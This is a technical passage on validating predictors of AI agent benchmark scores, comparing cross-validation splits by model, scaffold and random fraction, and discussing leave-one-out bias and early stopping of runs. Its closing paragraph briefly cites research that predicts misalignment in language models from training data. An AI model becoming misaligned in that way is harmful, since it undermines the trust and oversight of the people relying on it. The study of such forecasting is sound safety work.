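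Most of the accuracy comes from knowing the model. On Terminal-Bench, the same-model average is off by 4.9 points when the model and scaffold are both familiar, and Bulut's more elaborate method improves on that by less than a point. On SWE-bench, Bulut's method is no better than the same-model average. When the model and scaffold are both unfamiliar, the method can only predict close to the overall average, so its error mainly reflects how unusual those agents are. The 19.6-point error on Terminal-Bench is also very uncertain because it comes from only eight such runs.

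The additive rule does badly when the model and scaffold are both familiar, probably because it counts a strong model twice. Suppose the overall average is 50%, and a scaffold averages 70% only because developers run strong models in it. If another strong model also averages 70%, the rule predicts that it will score 70 + 70 − 50 = 90% in that scaffold. Bulut's method avoids this by estimating the model and scaffold abilities together.

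When only one part is familiar, however, the additive rule predicts better than Bulut's method on SWE-bench. If the model is the unfamiliar part, the rule just predicts the scaffold's average score. That average partly reflects the strength of the models previously used with the scaffold, an effect Bulut's method tries to remove. But as Bulut notes, teams choose models and scaffolds together. A scaffold used mostly with strong models may well be paired with another strong one, so removing this effect can make the prediction worse.

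The intervals were about right for new combinations but much too narrow for repeated pairs, where they contained the full-benchmark ability only 58 percent of the time. An earlier run on 500 tasks measures that run's ability very precisely, and the method applies the same precision to the next run with the same labels, even though the two runs may differ in scaffold version, prompts, number of attempts or luck. A near-copy in the training data can therefore give an accurate prediction but leave the researcher too confident in it.

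How well the names of a model and a scaffold predict the score of a new combination depends on the size of the model–scaffold interaction. Bulut simulated leaderboards with 15 models and 6 scaffolds, in which developers had run 30 or 60 percent of the possible pairs. When the interaction had a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds, predicted scores for the missing pairs were off by about 5 points. At 1.0, they were off by 14 to 15 points. Running more of the pairs reduced the error, but adding more tasks made little difference. In the real data, the standard deviation was between 0.3 and 0.6, closer to the 0.3 case than to the 1.0 case.

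Names are also of little use for predicting which tasks an agent will solve. For any one run, Bulut's method ranks tasks by difficulty alone, so it separates solved from unsolved tasks no better than the tasks' past pass rates do.

Running just 25 tasks gives much better predictions than names alone. Across all the held-out SWE-bench runs, predictions from names were off by about 9.5 points on average. The error fell to 3.2 points when Bulut instead used each run's results on 25 tasks, choosing each task to suit the current estimate of the run's ability. With 25 random tasks, the error was 4.8 points if Bulut accounted for the tasks' difficulty and 7.0 if the prediction was simply the share of tasks solved.

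### Why the pooled predictions can come out backwards

Each round of leave-one-agent-out predicts only one agent, and rank correlation can't be computed from a single agent. The researcher therefore has to pool the predictions from all the rounds, which can distort the results because each round uses a different set of training agents.

Suppose three agents score 20, 40 and 60, and a predictor ignores everything about the held-out agent and always predicts the average of the others:

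| Actual score | Scores of the other agents | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 and 60 | 50 |
| 40 | 20 and 60 | 40 |
| 60 | 20 and 40 | 30 |

The correlation between the predictions and the actual scores is −1. The predictor has no information about which agents are better, so a fair test would show no correlation. The correlation is negative because each agent's prediction is the average score of the other agents, which falls when a strong agent is removed and rises when a weak one is.

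If n agents have mean score ȳ, holding out an agent with score yᵢ leaves the others with an average of (nȳ − yᵢ)/(n − 1), which falls as yᵢ rises, however many agents there are. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe’er and Korem, 2025) proves that this perfect negative correlation between the held-out value and the training average exists in any leave-one-out test. The paper also found that nested cross-validation does not remove the resulting bias.

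The bias affects score measures much less than rank measures. For a predictor that always gives the average of the other agents, R² is

1 − (n / (n − 1))²

Predicting each agent's score as the average of the others gives an R² of −1.25 for three agents, −0.19 for 12 and −0.02 for 101, with a rank correlation of −1 in every case. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, suggest a correction. The average used as a comparison is itself estimated from limited data, so its expected squared error is (n + 1)/n times the variance of the scores. With their version of R², the same predictor gets −1/(n² − 1), which is −0.007 for 12 agents. The average error in points, which Bulut uses, also has little bias, since leaving out one of 143 runs increases the error of the overall average by less than 1 percent.

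The same reversal can happen among the runs of a single model. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.1 scores 51% in CORE-Agent and 42% in Claude Code. Predicting each run from the other gives 42% for CORE-Agent and 51% for Claude Code, which reverses their order. The same-model average can rank different models well, but in a leave-one-agent-out test it always reverses the order of any one model's scaffolds.

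Researchers in biology and medicine have run into this bias many times. They often measure predictions by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is how often a case with the outcome gets a higher prediction than a case without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, found AUCs below 0.3 on random data when they pooled predictions from ten-fold cross-validation. Zhou, Vales and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic bias of correlation coefficient may explain negative accuracy of genomic prediction*, identified the same kind of problem as the cause of puzzling negative correlations in studies that predict traits from DNA.

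The bias is worse for methods that pull predictions toward the average, such as ridge regression. Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023) simulated small medical studies in *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias…*. In the worst case, leave-one-out underestimated the AUC by 0.274 for ridge regression, but by only about a quarter as much without a ridge penalty. Its estimate of the average squared error was nearly unbiased. The AUC bias affects tuning as well as testing, because a researcher who picks the penalty with the best pooled leave-one-out AUC will tend to choose one that is too weak. Ndzomga avoids this tuning problem by fixing the ridge penalty in advance.

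### When the bias matters for task subsets

A predictor that uses an agent's results on a good task subset needs to rely much less on the average. For ordinary least squares, Tipton shows that the expected covariance between actual scores and leave-one-out predictions is proportional to nρ² − 1, where n is the number of agents and ρ² is the share of the variation in scores explainable by the subset results. The covariance is negative only if ρ² is below 1/n, which is about 8 percent for 12 agents and 1 percent for 101.

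The same expression can be written as

(n − 1)ρ² − (1 − ρ²)

The second part is the effect of the bias, which shrinks toward zero as the subset becomes more informative. On CORE-Bench Hard, which has 38 agents in Ndzomga's data, the expected correlation between the subset average and the full score was 0.87, so ρ² is about 0.76. At that value, the bias lowers the covariance by less than 1 percent.

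Tests on real data also suggest that the bias is small when the predictors are good. Austin and colleagues ran ridge regression on 19 data sets, each cut to 50 cases. Correcting for the bias left the median R² at 0.44. When they gave the predictor only a two-number summary of each case, the correction raised the median from 0.15 to 0.17. Among Ndzomga's benchmarks, Online Mind2Web is probably one of the most susceptible to the bias, since it has only 22 agents and its tasks are barely related. The bias matters much more for predictions from names when both the model and the scaffold are unfamiliar.

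Ndzomga's rank predictions mostly avoid the problem because they use an agent's average result on the chosen tasks, without a fitted formula. The training agents still affect which tasks are chosen, though. In the earlier example of a task that three of ten agents solve, the filter drops the task when one of those three is held out. When one of the other seven is held out, the pass rate is 33 percent, so the task stays. The task therefore counts against the seven that failed it but gives no credit to the three that solved it, so it separates the two groups less than it would in a fixed subset. With 101 agents, removing one changes a pass rate by at most about one percentage point, so this should affect few tasks.

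Austin and colleagues correct for the false correlation by removing one more training case, chosen to bring the training average as close as possible to the overall average without passing it. In the three-agent example, holding out the agent with 20 means also removing the one with 60, and vice versa. Every prediction is then 40, and the false correlation disappears. The drawback is that each predictor has one fewer agent to learn from. They advise against subtracting the training average from each prediction instead, because in some cases this made methods look better than they were.

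Geroldinger and colleagues recommend leave-pair-out as one alternative for measuring rankings. The researcher holds out two cases, predicts both from the same training data and checks whether the predictions put them in the right order. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) describes a version that also produces a full ranking and gave nearly unbiased estimates of the AUC. For agents, the researcher would choose one task subset for each pair and compare the two agents on it. Terminal-Bench's 101 agents form 5,050 pairs, but the test uses the existing result table, so it needs more computation but no new agent runs.

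## Holding out every agent that shares a scaffold or a model

When a researcher holds out a single agent, other agents that use its scaffold usually stay in the training data. Leave-one-scaffold-out removes them too, so it tests how well a prediction method works for a scaffold that nobody has run on the benchmark. In each round, the researcher removes all the rows for one scaffold. As in leave-one-agent-out, they then choose the tasks and fit the predictor using only the remaining rows, and predict the results of every removed agent.

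Each scaffold gives one fold, so Ndzomga's Terminal-Bench data has 23 folds under this split and 101 under leave-one-agent-out. (Chemists also use the term "scaffold split", but there, as in *Monroe* (2026), it means keeping molecules with the same core structure on the same side of the split.)

The predictions within a fold come from the same training agents, so a researcher can rank the fold's agents without the false correlation that pooling causes in leave-one-agent-out. But these agents share a scaffold, so ranking them only tests whether the method can compare models in a new scaffold. To test whether it can also distinguish a good new scaffold from a bad one, the researcher has to rank the held-out agents together with the training agents.

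### Holding out a model instead

Leave-one-model-out follows the same steps but removes every agent that uses a given model. It mimics what happens when a developer releases a new model and people run it in scaffolds already on the leaderboard.

Leave-one-scaffold-out does not test this, because the held-out agents' models usually stay in the training data, paired with other scaffolds. In the six-agent example, holding out scaffold X leaves results for all three models, and holding out model A leaves results for all three scaffolds.

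Predicting how a new model will perform in a new scaffold calls for a stricter test. The researcher predicts one agent at a time, training only on agents that share neither its model nor its scaffold. If 10 models have each run in the same 5 scaffolds, there are 50 agents. Holding out one model leaves 45 for training, holding out one scaffold leaves 40, and holding out both leaves 36.

Leave-one-model-out gives little evidence when there are few models, however many runs each model has. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) used it to test whether scores from a separate set of probe tests of a model's abilities help predict which of its runs succeed. The data had 432 observations but only six models, and so six folds. Adding the probe scores barely changed the accuracy, but with six models, such a small difference could easily depend on which ones the researchers included.

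*Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) held out each of 100 models in turn and predicted its success rate on simulated household tasks without running it on them. The held-out model only had to compute the likelihood of each step in 500 recorded runs by two other models. The average likelihood was a weak predictor of success rate, but the pattern of which actions the model rated as likely in which situations was a strong one. The 100 models probably include close relatives, such as several sizes of one model, and these stay in the training data when one of them is held out. Predicting a model from a new family may therefore be harder.

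Missing labels cause a similar problem. Some SWE-bench runs in Bulut's data have no disclosed model, and any of them could use the held-out model. Properly holding out a model also means removing every run that combines it with other models.

### What counts as a separate scaffold

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) includes even the way the software reads a model's output in the scaffold. If changing any such detail made a new scaffold, nearly every update would create one. Researchers need a looser rule for deciding when two agents share a scaffold, and the right rule depends on what they want to predict.

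Treating all releases of a scaffold as one, as Bulut does, suits leave-one-scaffold-out because it keeps near-copies out of the training data. Predicting results for the next release needs a separately reported test that holds out only the newest version. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) make a similar distinction when they study whether a model's training carries over to other scaffolds. They test the move from Claude Code 2.0.76 to 2.1.73 separately from the move to a different scaffold.

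A small technical difference can still have a large effect. Thangarajah and colleagues found that SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, a model trained for software work, solved 44.2% of SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code but only 8.4% in OpenCode. OpenCode could not read the format of the model's tool calls, so most runs contained no usable action. A similar gap could appear between two versions of the same scaffold if a new release changed how it reads tool calls.

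Claude Code is designed for Anthropic's models, so on many leaderboards, holding it out removes only Claude agents. The fold then tests predictions only for Claude models in a new scaffold. Anthropic may also have trained its models to work in Claude Code. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites a finding that proprietary models do best in their developers' own agent software, although Gemini 3 Pro, which scored lower in Gemini CLI, is an exception.

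The split hides a scaffold from the predictor, but it can't undo the model's training. The *DCAS* results show how much this could matter. Two of the models were fine-tuned, or given extra training, on runs recorded in OpenHands. Suppose a researcher holds out OpenHands and predicts each model's score there from its average in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The last two columns are new calculations from the published scores:

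| Model | Score in OpenHands | Average in the other three | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before fine-tuning | 29.0% | 16.5% | 12.5 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, after fine-tuning | 52.6% | 30.1% | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, before fine-tuning | 25.2% | 22.8% | 2.4 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, after fine-tuning | 49.7% | 34.1% | 15.6 |

For both models, the error is at least 10 points larger after fine-tuning. Thangarajah and colleagues took three of the four OpenHands scores from earlier reports, so differences in how people ran the tests may explain some of the gap. Ge and colleagues warn that their method, which adds a model ability to a scaffold ability, may stop working as developers train more models alongside specialized scaffolds.

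If only one agent uses a scaffold, holding out the scaffold is the same as holding out that agent, as with CZ in the six-agent example. If the agent's model also appears nowhere else, both parts of the agent are new. This is common on SWE-bench Verified, where 39 of the 65 scaffolds in Bulut's data ran only one model and most models appear in only one scaffold. The Terminal-Bench data has more overlap, with 29 of 55 models appearing in more than one scaffold.

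Bulut's analysis suggests a cleaner test. Bulut dropped every run whose model had only one scaffold or whose scaffold had only one model, and repeated this until no such runs remained. Every remaining model therefore still has runs in the data when any one scaffold is held out, as does every remaining scaffold when any one model is held out. But the filter keeps only 35 of 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified and 98 of 143 on Terminal-Bench.

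The choice of average also matters when some scaffolds have only one agent. If every scaffold counts equally, a scaffold with one agent has as much weight as Terminus 2, which has 30 agents in Ndzomga's data. Counting every agent equally instead gives Terminus 2 nearly a third of the total weight. A study should state which average it uses.

### When there are only two scaffolds

The seven benchmarks that Ndzomga took from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard each have two scaffolds. Leave-one-scaffold-out then means training on the agents in one scaffold, predicting the results of those in the other, and then swapping the two. On CORE-Bench Hard, for example, one scaffold was written for the benchmark and the other is general-purpose, so the split tests whether results from each can predict results from the other. These two tests are weak evidence of how well the method would predict results in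 a third scaffold.

The training agents also provide no information about how results differ between scaffolds. Suppose 60 percent of the agents in one scaffold solve a task, but only 5 percent do in the other, which lacks a tool that the task requires. The mid-range filter keeps the task when trained on the first scaffold, even though the task barely helps to rank agents in the second.

USACO has two scaffolds but no leave-one-scaffold-out result. The leaderboard's *USACO* page lists 13 runs, and its page for the scaffold *USACO Episodic + Semantic* lists 12 models. The remaining run is apparently a second run of GPT-4.1, in the other scaffold. Holding out *USACO Episodic + Semantic* would leave one training agent, which attempted each task once, so every task would have a pass rate of 0 or 100 percent and the mid-range filter would remove them all. Holding out the other scaffold would leave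 12 training agents but only one agent to predict, which is too few to rank.

### Separating an unfamiliar scaffold from a smaller training set

Holding out a popular scaffold also leaves much less training data. On Terminal-Bench, holding out Terminus 2 leaves 71 training agents, compared with 100 when the held-out scaffold has only one agent. If predictions for Terminus 2 are poor, the cause could be the unfamiliar scaffold or the smaller training set.

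A control with random removals could separate the two. For each Terminus 2 agent, the researcher would remove that agent and 29 others drawn at random from the remaining 100. This also leaves 71 training agents, but on average about 21 of them use Terminus 2. The researcher would predict the removed Terminus 2 agent from both training sets, repeat the random draw many times and compare the average errors. Any extra error under leave-one-scaffold-out would come from which agents are missing, since both training sets are the same size.

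The random draws should keep any agents that use the held-out agent's model in other scaffolds, because leave-one-scaffold-out keeps them too. Both tests predict the same 30 agents, so a difference in R² can't come from a difference in the spread of their scores. The control needs only the existing result table.

Losing training agents would probably matter most on the smaller benchmarks. According to Tipton's formula, estimating the weights for five chosen tasks without a ridge penalty increases expected squared error by about 6 percent with 100 training agents and 9 percent with 71. CORE-Bench Hard has 38 agents in Ndzomga's data. If the two scaffolds had 19 each, the increase would be 19 percent when holding out one agent and 46 percent when holding out a scaffold. Holding out a scaffold could therefore make predictions noticeably worse even if the two scaffolds were identical.

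Another solution is to run every model in every scaffold. *When Agents Fail* (2026) did this on four benchmarks, with four models, four scaffolds and four attempts at each task. Holding out any model or scaffold removes four of the 16 agents, so a researcher could compare the two splits without adjusting for the number of agents removed. On two other benchmarks, one model could not handle the images or other media in the tasks, which left 12 agents. There, holding out a model removes four agents and holding out a scaffold removes three. Even with all 16 agents, either split leaves only 12 for training.

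### Predicting from an agent's early steps

Shi and colleagues tested EarlyEval, a method that saves money by stopping runs early, on both held-out models and held-out scaffolds. The agent starts every task, and after each step one predictor estimates the chance that the run will succeed and another the chance that it will fail. If either estimate reaches a threshold, EarlyEval stops the run and records the predicted outcome. If neither ever does, the run finishes and EarlyEval records the actual outcome.

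In one recorded run, an OpenHands agent took 45 steps to fix a bug in how a program wrote file paths. It made its only change to the program's code at step 23 and spent the rest of the run testing. An observer who knew the correct fix could have stopped the run after step 23 and recorded the same result in about half the steps.

To train the predictors, Shi and colleagues cut each recorded run into partial runs (the first step, the first two steps and so on) and labeled each with the run's final outcome. They described every partial run with several hundred numbers. Some concern behavior, such as how many files the agent has read, when it first edited one and whether it keeps repeating a command. Others summarize the text of the task, the agent's actions and the output it received. On SWE-bench Verified, a third set compares the agent's work with the correct solution. The other two benchmarks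 have no published solutions, so EarlyEval uses only the first two sets there.

Both predictors are large collections of decision trees and run in under a millisecond. Shi and colleagues calibrated the predicted probabilities on runs held out from fitting, so that outcomes given a probability of 0.9 should occur about 90 percent of the time.

They collected more than 21,000 runs from three benchmarks:

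| Benchmark | Agents | Models and scaffolds | Recorded runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 16 models in mini-SWE-agent | 7,805 |
| Toolathlon (108 tasks that require many tools) | 22 | 22 models in the benchmark's own scaffold | 7,116 |
| Terminal-Bench | 37 | several models in several scaffolds | 6,757 |

The splits on SWE-bench Verified and Toolathlon hold out one agent at a time. All the agents on each benchmark share a scaffold, so each held-out agent is a new model in a scaffold already seen in training. This makes leave-one-agent-out and leave-one-model-out the same test. Leave-one-scaffold-out is impossible because it would leave no agents to train on.

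For each benchmark, Shi and colleagues chose the lowest threshold that kept the average error in an agent's success rate to about two percentage points or less:

| | SWE-bench Verified | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Runs stopped early | 34.8% | 27.6% |
| Stopped runs with the correct outcome | 95.0% | 96.6% |
| Steps saved | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Input tokens saved | 32.7% | 44.1% |
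| Output tokens saved | 28.7% | 29.4% |
| Average error in success rate | 1.1 points | 0.9 points |
| Spearman's ρ with the full ranking | 0.991 | 0.994 |

Lowering the threshold saves more steps but makes the scores less accurate. At 0.75, EarlyEval saved 63.4 percent of steps on SWE-bench Verified, and the average error rose to 4.1 points. On Toolathlon, almost all the savings came from predicting failure, because the success predictor hardly ever reached its threshold.

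Some of the high rank correlation is automatic, because about two-thirds of the SWE-bench runs finished normally, so their real results count toward both rankings. The overlap between a task subset and the full benchmark also raises the correlation. The Toolathlon ranking figures may also contain an error. Shi and colleagues report that 70 percent of the 22 agents kept their exact rank, but no whole number of agents gives that figure, since 15 would be 68 percent and 16 would be 73 percent. Both the 70 percent and the ρ of 0.994 match their figures for one of the Terminal-Bench tests, where 26 of 37 agents is 70 percent.

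Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) also predicted outcomes from partial runs. In *Divergent Paths*, they report that their method works for models and tasks that were not in its training data. They used it to stop unpromising runs while training an agent, which cut computation by up to 47.3 percent.

### New models and new scaffolds on Terminal-Bench

The Terminal-Bench agents use several scaffolds, so Shi and colleagues could hold out agents by model and by scaffold. For each of the 37 agents, they trained EarlyEval once without any agent that used the same model and once without any agent that used the same scaffold. These are the training sets that leave-one-model-out and leave-one-scaffold-out would use. Shi and colleagues did not report a test that removed both groups at once.

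The chosen threshold was 0.90 for the test with the model removed and 0.85 for the test with the scaffold removed. The table gives the results at both thresholds. A predictor's precision is the share of correct predictions among the runs it stopped.

| Removed from training | Threshold | Steps saved | Precision of success predictor | Precision of failure predictor | Average error in success rate |
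|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.85 | 35.4% | 81.8% | 88.0% | 3.2 points |
| Same model | 0.90 (chosen) | 25.4% | 82.7% | 89.4% | 2.1 points |
| Same scaffold | 0.85 (chosen) | 17.7% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 2.0 points |
| Same scaffold | 0.90 | 7.0% | 77.0% | 93.3% | 0.8 points |

At the chosen thresholds, the average error is about the same in both tests, so it's fair to compare the savings. EarlyEval saved 25.4 percent of steps for new models and 17.7 percent for new scaffolds, which is about 30 percent less. At equal thresholds, the gap in savings is larger, but the errors are smaller for new scaffolds because EarlyEval stops fewer of their runs.

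The success predictor was less reliable for new scaffolds than for new models. Its precision was 82.7 percent with the model held out and 69.0 percent with the scaffold held out, but part of that gap comes from the different thresholds. With a threshold of 0.90 in both tests, precision was 82.7 and 77.0 percent. These figures are also rather uncertain, since the predictor stopped only about 110 runs in the model test and 190 in the scaffold test.

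The failure predictor was slightly more precise for new scaffolds than for new models, but at a threshold of 0.85 it stopped only 11.2 percent of runs, compared with 26.8 percent for new models. An unfamiliar scaffold seems to have made its estimates less extreme, so only the clearest failures reached the threshold.

Shi and colleagues conclude that a new scaffold is harder for EarlyEval than a new model, because the scaffold shapes the order and rhythm of an agent's steps. This is plausible, since the same count of edits or commands can mean different things in different scaffolds. In mini-SWE-agent, the model can only act through shell commands, while other scaffolds have separate tools for planning or editing. EarlyEval also relies heavily on behavioral data, without which its savings on SWE-bench Verified fell from 26.0 to 16.4 percent of steps. But they do not report how many training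 agents were left after each removal, so the size of the training set could explain some of the difference between scaffolds and models. Removing the same number of agents at random would show whether it does.

The rankings seem to show the opposite, with a Spearman's ρ of 0.959 with the model removed and 0.994 with the scaffold removed, but this may be partly because fewer runs were stopped in the scaffold test. Shi and colleagues used only the failure predictor for these rankings, at the chosen thresholds. It stopped 19.3 percent of runs with the model removed and 11.2 percent with the scaffold removed. All other runs kept their real results, so with a threshold too high to stop any run, ρ would be 1 and nothing would be saved.

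Every mistake by the failure predictor turns a success into a failure, so mistakes can only lower an agent's score. The ranking of agents can change when some lose more points than others. With Claude Opus 4.5 held out, its score fell by 4.6 points in OpenHands but only 1.2 in Claude Code.

A fair comparison of the rankings would need thresholds that save about the same share of steps. With the model held out, the failure predictor saved 24.6 percent of steps at a threshold of 0.90, with an average error of 2.0 points. With the scaffold held out, it saved 26.6 percent at a threshold of 0.75, with an average error of 3.1 points. Shi and colleagues give no ρ for the scaffold test at 0.75, so their results do not show whether new models or new scaffolds disturb the ranking more.

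## Holding out a random fraction of agents

A random split holds out agents regardless of their scaffold, whereas leave-one-scaffold-out holds out agents that share one. Ndzomga holds out a random 20 percent of a benchmark's agents, uses the other 80 percent to choose tasks and fit the predictor, and then predicts the held-out agents' results. Ndzomga does this 100 times, with a new random split each time.

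Each agent is held out about 20 times, but the exact number varies by chance. Five-fold cross-validation removes this variation. The researcher shuffles the agents, divides them into five groups of about the same size, and predicts each group from the other four. Repeating this with 20 shuffles also takes 100 rounds, and every agent is held out exactly 20 times.

The held-out agents are chosen at random, so on average they have the same mix of models, scaffolds and submission dates as the training agents. A random split therefore estimates how accurate the predictions would be for more agents from the same population. This is sometimes the right thing to estimate. Suppose a leaderboard's operators receive 100 agents in a month and can afford to run only 80 of them on every task. If they pick the other 20 at random and run them on a subset of tasks, a random split closely matches their situation.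 But it gives a poor estimate of accuracy on next month's agents if those use new models.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, recommends choosing the split only after deciding what will be new when people use the predictor. It adds that repeating a split makes the result depend less on one arbitrary division, but doesn't correct a division made at the wrong level. *Beyond Group Splits* (2026) gives an example in which the task was to predict from images how many days a stored avocado had left. With random splits of the images, other images of the same avocado could be in the training data. The average error was 1.76 days, and it varied by only about 0.02 days across ten splits. The error rose to 2.3 days with whole avocados held out, and to 3.6 days with all the avocados from one storage regime held out. The random splits gave a stable estimate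 of the error on new images of familiar avocados, but that estimate is of little use for new avocados.

Near-copies of agents, such as one model at several reasoning-effort settings, cause the same problem. Bowyer and colleagues had results for some models at several temperatures (which control how random the output is), and they kept all of each model's results on the same side of each split.

Bowyer and colleagues also drew their training models from ten bands of full scores to cover the whole range, so a held-out model is unlikely to be far better than every training model. When they trained on weaker models and predicted stronger ones, their own method lost its lead to one based on prediction-powered inference, which uses some of a new model's actual results to correct the predictions. The best method under random splits may therefore be the wrong choice for a leaderboard where each month's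 agents are stronger than the previous month's.

### Familiar and unfamiliar agents in one test

A random split mixes easy and hard predictions. In the six-agent example, 20 percent is only about one agent, so suppose the researcher holds out two. There are 15 possible pairs, and each agent appears in five of them. The table counts how often each held-out agent's model and scaffold still appear among the four training agents:

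| Held-out agent | Both still appear | Only one appears | Neither appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| AX | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| AY | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| BX | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| BY | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| CX | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| CZ | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 11 | 1 |

For example, AY is harder to predict when the other held-out agent is AX or BY. Holding out AX as well leaves no training agent with model A, and holding out BY leaves none with scaffold Y. When CZ is held out, its scaffold is always unfamiliar, and if CX is held out too, model C is also unfamiliar.

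Both parts of the held-out agent are familiar in 18 of the 30 predictions (60 percent), compared with five out of six under leave-one-agent-out. The draws also differ in difficulty. Both held-out agents have two familiar parts in seven of the 15 pairs, while at least one agent has an unfamiliar part in the other eight.

On a larger leaderboard, a random split rarely holds out every agent that uses a popular model or scaffold. If two agents use a scaffold and one of them is held out, the other is also held out about 20 percent of the time. With three agents, the other two are both held out about 4 percent of the time. For Terminus 2, which 30 agents use in Ndzomga's data, the chance is practically zero. The unfamiliar scaffolds in a random split are therefore nearly all used by only one or two agents, and may be quite different from a major new scaffold that many developers adopt.

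Biologists who predict which proteins bind to each other have the same problem, because their test cases are also pairs. According to *SPRINT*, a paper on one such prediction program, Park and Marcotte sorted test pairs by whether both proteins, one or neither appeared in the training data. Every method they examined did much better on pairs with proteins from the training data. In nearly all the data sets used for cross-validation, most test pairs had two such proteins. But in a large database of human protein pairs, only 19 percent had two, while 49 percent had one and 32 percent had none.

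Bulut's five-fold test on SWE-bench Verified also used a random split, and its errors differed widely between these groups. A study that uses random splits should therefore report each group's errors separately.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Ge and colleagues randomly divided the agents on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0 into five folds. In each fold, they kept only the held-out agents that were easiest to predict, those whose model and scaffold both appeared in the training data. They predicted each agent's chance of solving each task from its model and scaffold abilities. On Terminal-Bench, a task counted as solved if at least half of the agent's attempts succeeded. They repeated the procedure with 20 shuffles.

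They measured the predictions by AUC, the fraction of success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher predicted probability, counting ties as half. Each success or failure is one agent's result on one task.

For example, suppose a strong agent solves an easy task and a hard one, and a weak agent solves only the easy one. A simple baseline uses each task's past pass rate as its prediction for both agents, say 80 percent for the easy task and 30 percent for the hard one. The only failure is the weak agent's on the hard task, with a prediction of 30 percent. Two of the three successes have a higher prediction and the third ties, so the AUC is 2.5/3, or 0.83. If another method lowers the weak agent's prediction on the hard task to 15 percent and raises the strong agent's to 50 percent, the AUC is 1.

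Ge and colleagues used the same kind of baseline. They also fitted a model to all the results, including the held-out ones, to see how high the AUC could go:

| Prediction | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's pass rate among training agents | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Task difficulty plus model and scaffold abilities | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Fitted to all results, including the held-out ones | 0.949 | 0.935 |

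Knowing the names of the model and scaffold closes about 80 percent of the gap between the baseline and the upper limit on SWE-bench Verified, and nearly 90 percent on Terminal-Bench. This is strong evidence that the names help tell good agents from bad ones, because the baseline makes the same predictions for every agent.

In Bulut's data, past pass rates alone give an AUC of 0.92 within a single run, so most of a high AUC can come from differences in task difficulty. AUC also depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every predicted probability would halve each agent's predicted full score without changing the AUC. A predictor with an AUC of 0.93 can therefore still make large errors when predicting an agent's score.

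In the six-agent example, dropping agents with unfamiliar parts would leave 18 of the 30 predictions and always exclude CZ. In the combined data from their four benchmarks, 46 of the 72 scaffolds occur only once, so agents in those scaffolds could never pass the filter. The results therefore apply to a developer who puts a known model into a known scaffold for the first time. They don't show how well the method would predict a newly released model's results.

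The uncertainty that Ge and colleagues report also doesn't account for the choice of agents. On Terminal-Bench, the 95% interval for the improvement over the baseline runs from 0.083 to 0.085. They calculated it by resampling the 20 shuffles, which all divide the same set of agents, so more shuffles would narrow the interval without adding any agents. The interval shows that the result depends little on how the agents were divided, but the improvement could differ by much more on another set of agents.

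### When the held-out group is small

The seven benchmarks that Ndzomga took from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard each have 13 to 38 agents, so a 20 percent sample contains only about three to eight. The same sample of Terminal-Bench, which has 101 agents, contains about 20.

Small groups cause particular trouble for R², which falls when the held-out agents happen to have similar scores. If e is the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) and s is the standard deviation of the held-out agents' actual scores, then

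R² = 1 − (e/s)²

With a typical error of 5 points, R² is 0.89 when the standard deviation is 15 points, 0.31 when it is 6 and −0.56 when it is 4.

Averaging over many draws doesn't solve the problem, because a narrow group lowers R² far more than a wide group can raise it. Suppose the scores on a leaderboard follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the typical error is 5 points however good the agent is. With h held-out agents, the average R² over many draws is

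1 − (h / (h − 3)) × (5/15)²

| Held-out agents | Average R² |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.87 |
| Very many | 0.89 |

The formula fails with three held-out agents, as on USACO, because all three occasionally have almost the same score. R² is then so negative that its average over splits doesn't converge. Leave-one-agent-out avoids this by pooling all agents' predictions into a single R². Equally accurate predictions can therefore give a lower average R² under random splits.

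Spearman's ρ also tends to be lower in small groups. Take the earlier example of five agents, P, Q, S, T and U, and a prediction that swaps Q and S. For all five agents, ρ is 0.90 and τ is 0.80. Three of the ten possible three-agent groups contain both Q and S, and in each of them ρ is 0.50 and τ is 0.33. The other seven groups are ordered correctly, so ρ and τ are both 1. The average ρ over the ten groups is therefore 0.85, while the average τ is still 0.80, because τ depends only on how many pairs are in the right order and every pair is equally likely to be drawn.

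Ndzomga's results fit this pattern, since random splits give about the same τ as leave-one-agent-out but a lower ρ and a much lower R². Some of the drop in R² may be real, because a random split also leaves fewer agents to learn from.

For these reasons, the average error in points is a better measure than R² for comparing random splits with other tests. *Beyond Group Splits* prefers it for the same reasons. A researcher can also compute R² by adding up the squared errors from all the draws and comparing them with the spread of scores on the whole leaderboard, which is the same for every draw. Bowyer and colleagues similarly scale each data set's errors by the spread of its scores when combining them.

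The results of individual draws are also worth reporting, because they can vary a great deal. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested a method for predicting misalignment in language models from their training data. Across 200 random splits that held out both models and data sets, the method's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82. A study with only one split could have reported an AUC anywhere in that range. The paper attributes the wide range to differences in how the models respond to the same data sets, so the AUC depends heavily on which models and data sets are held out.

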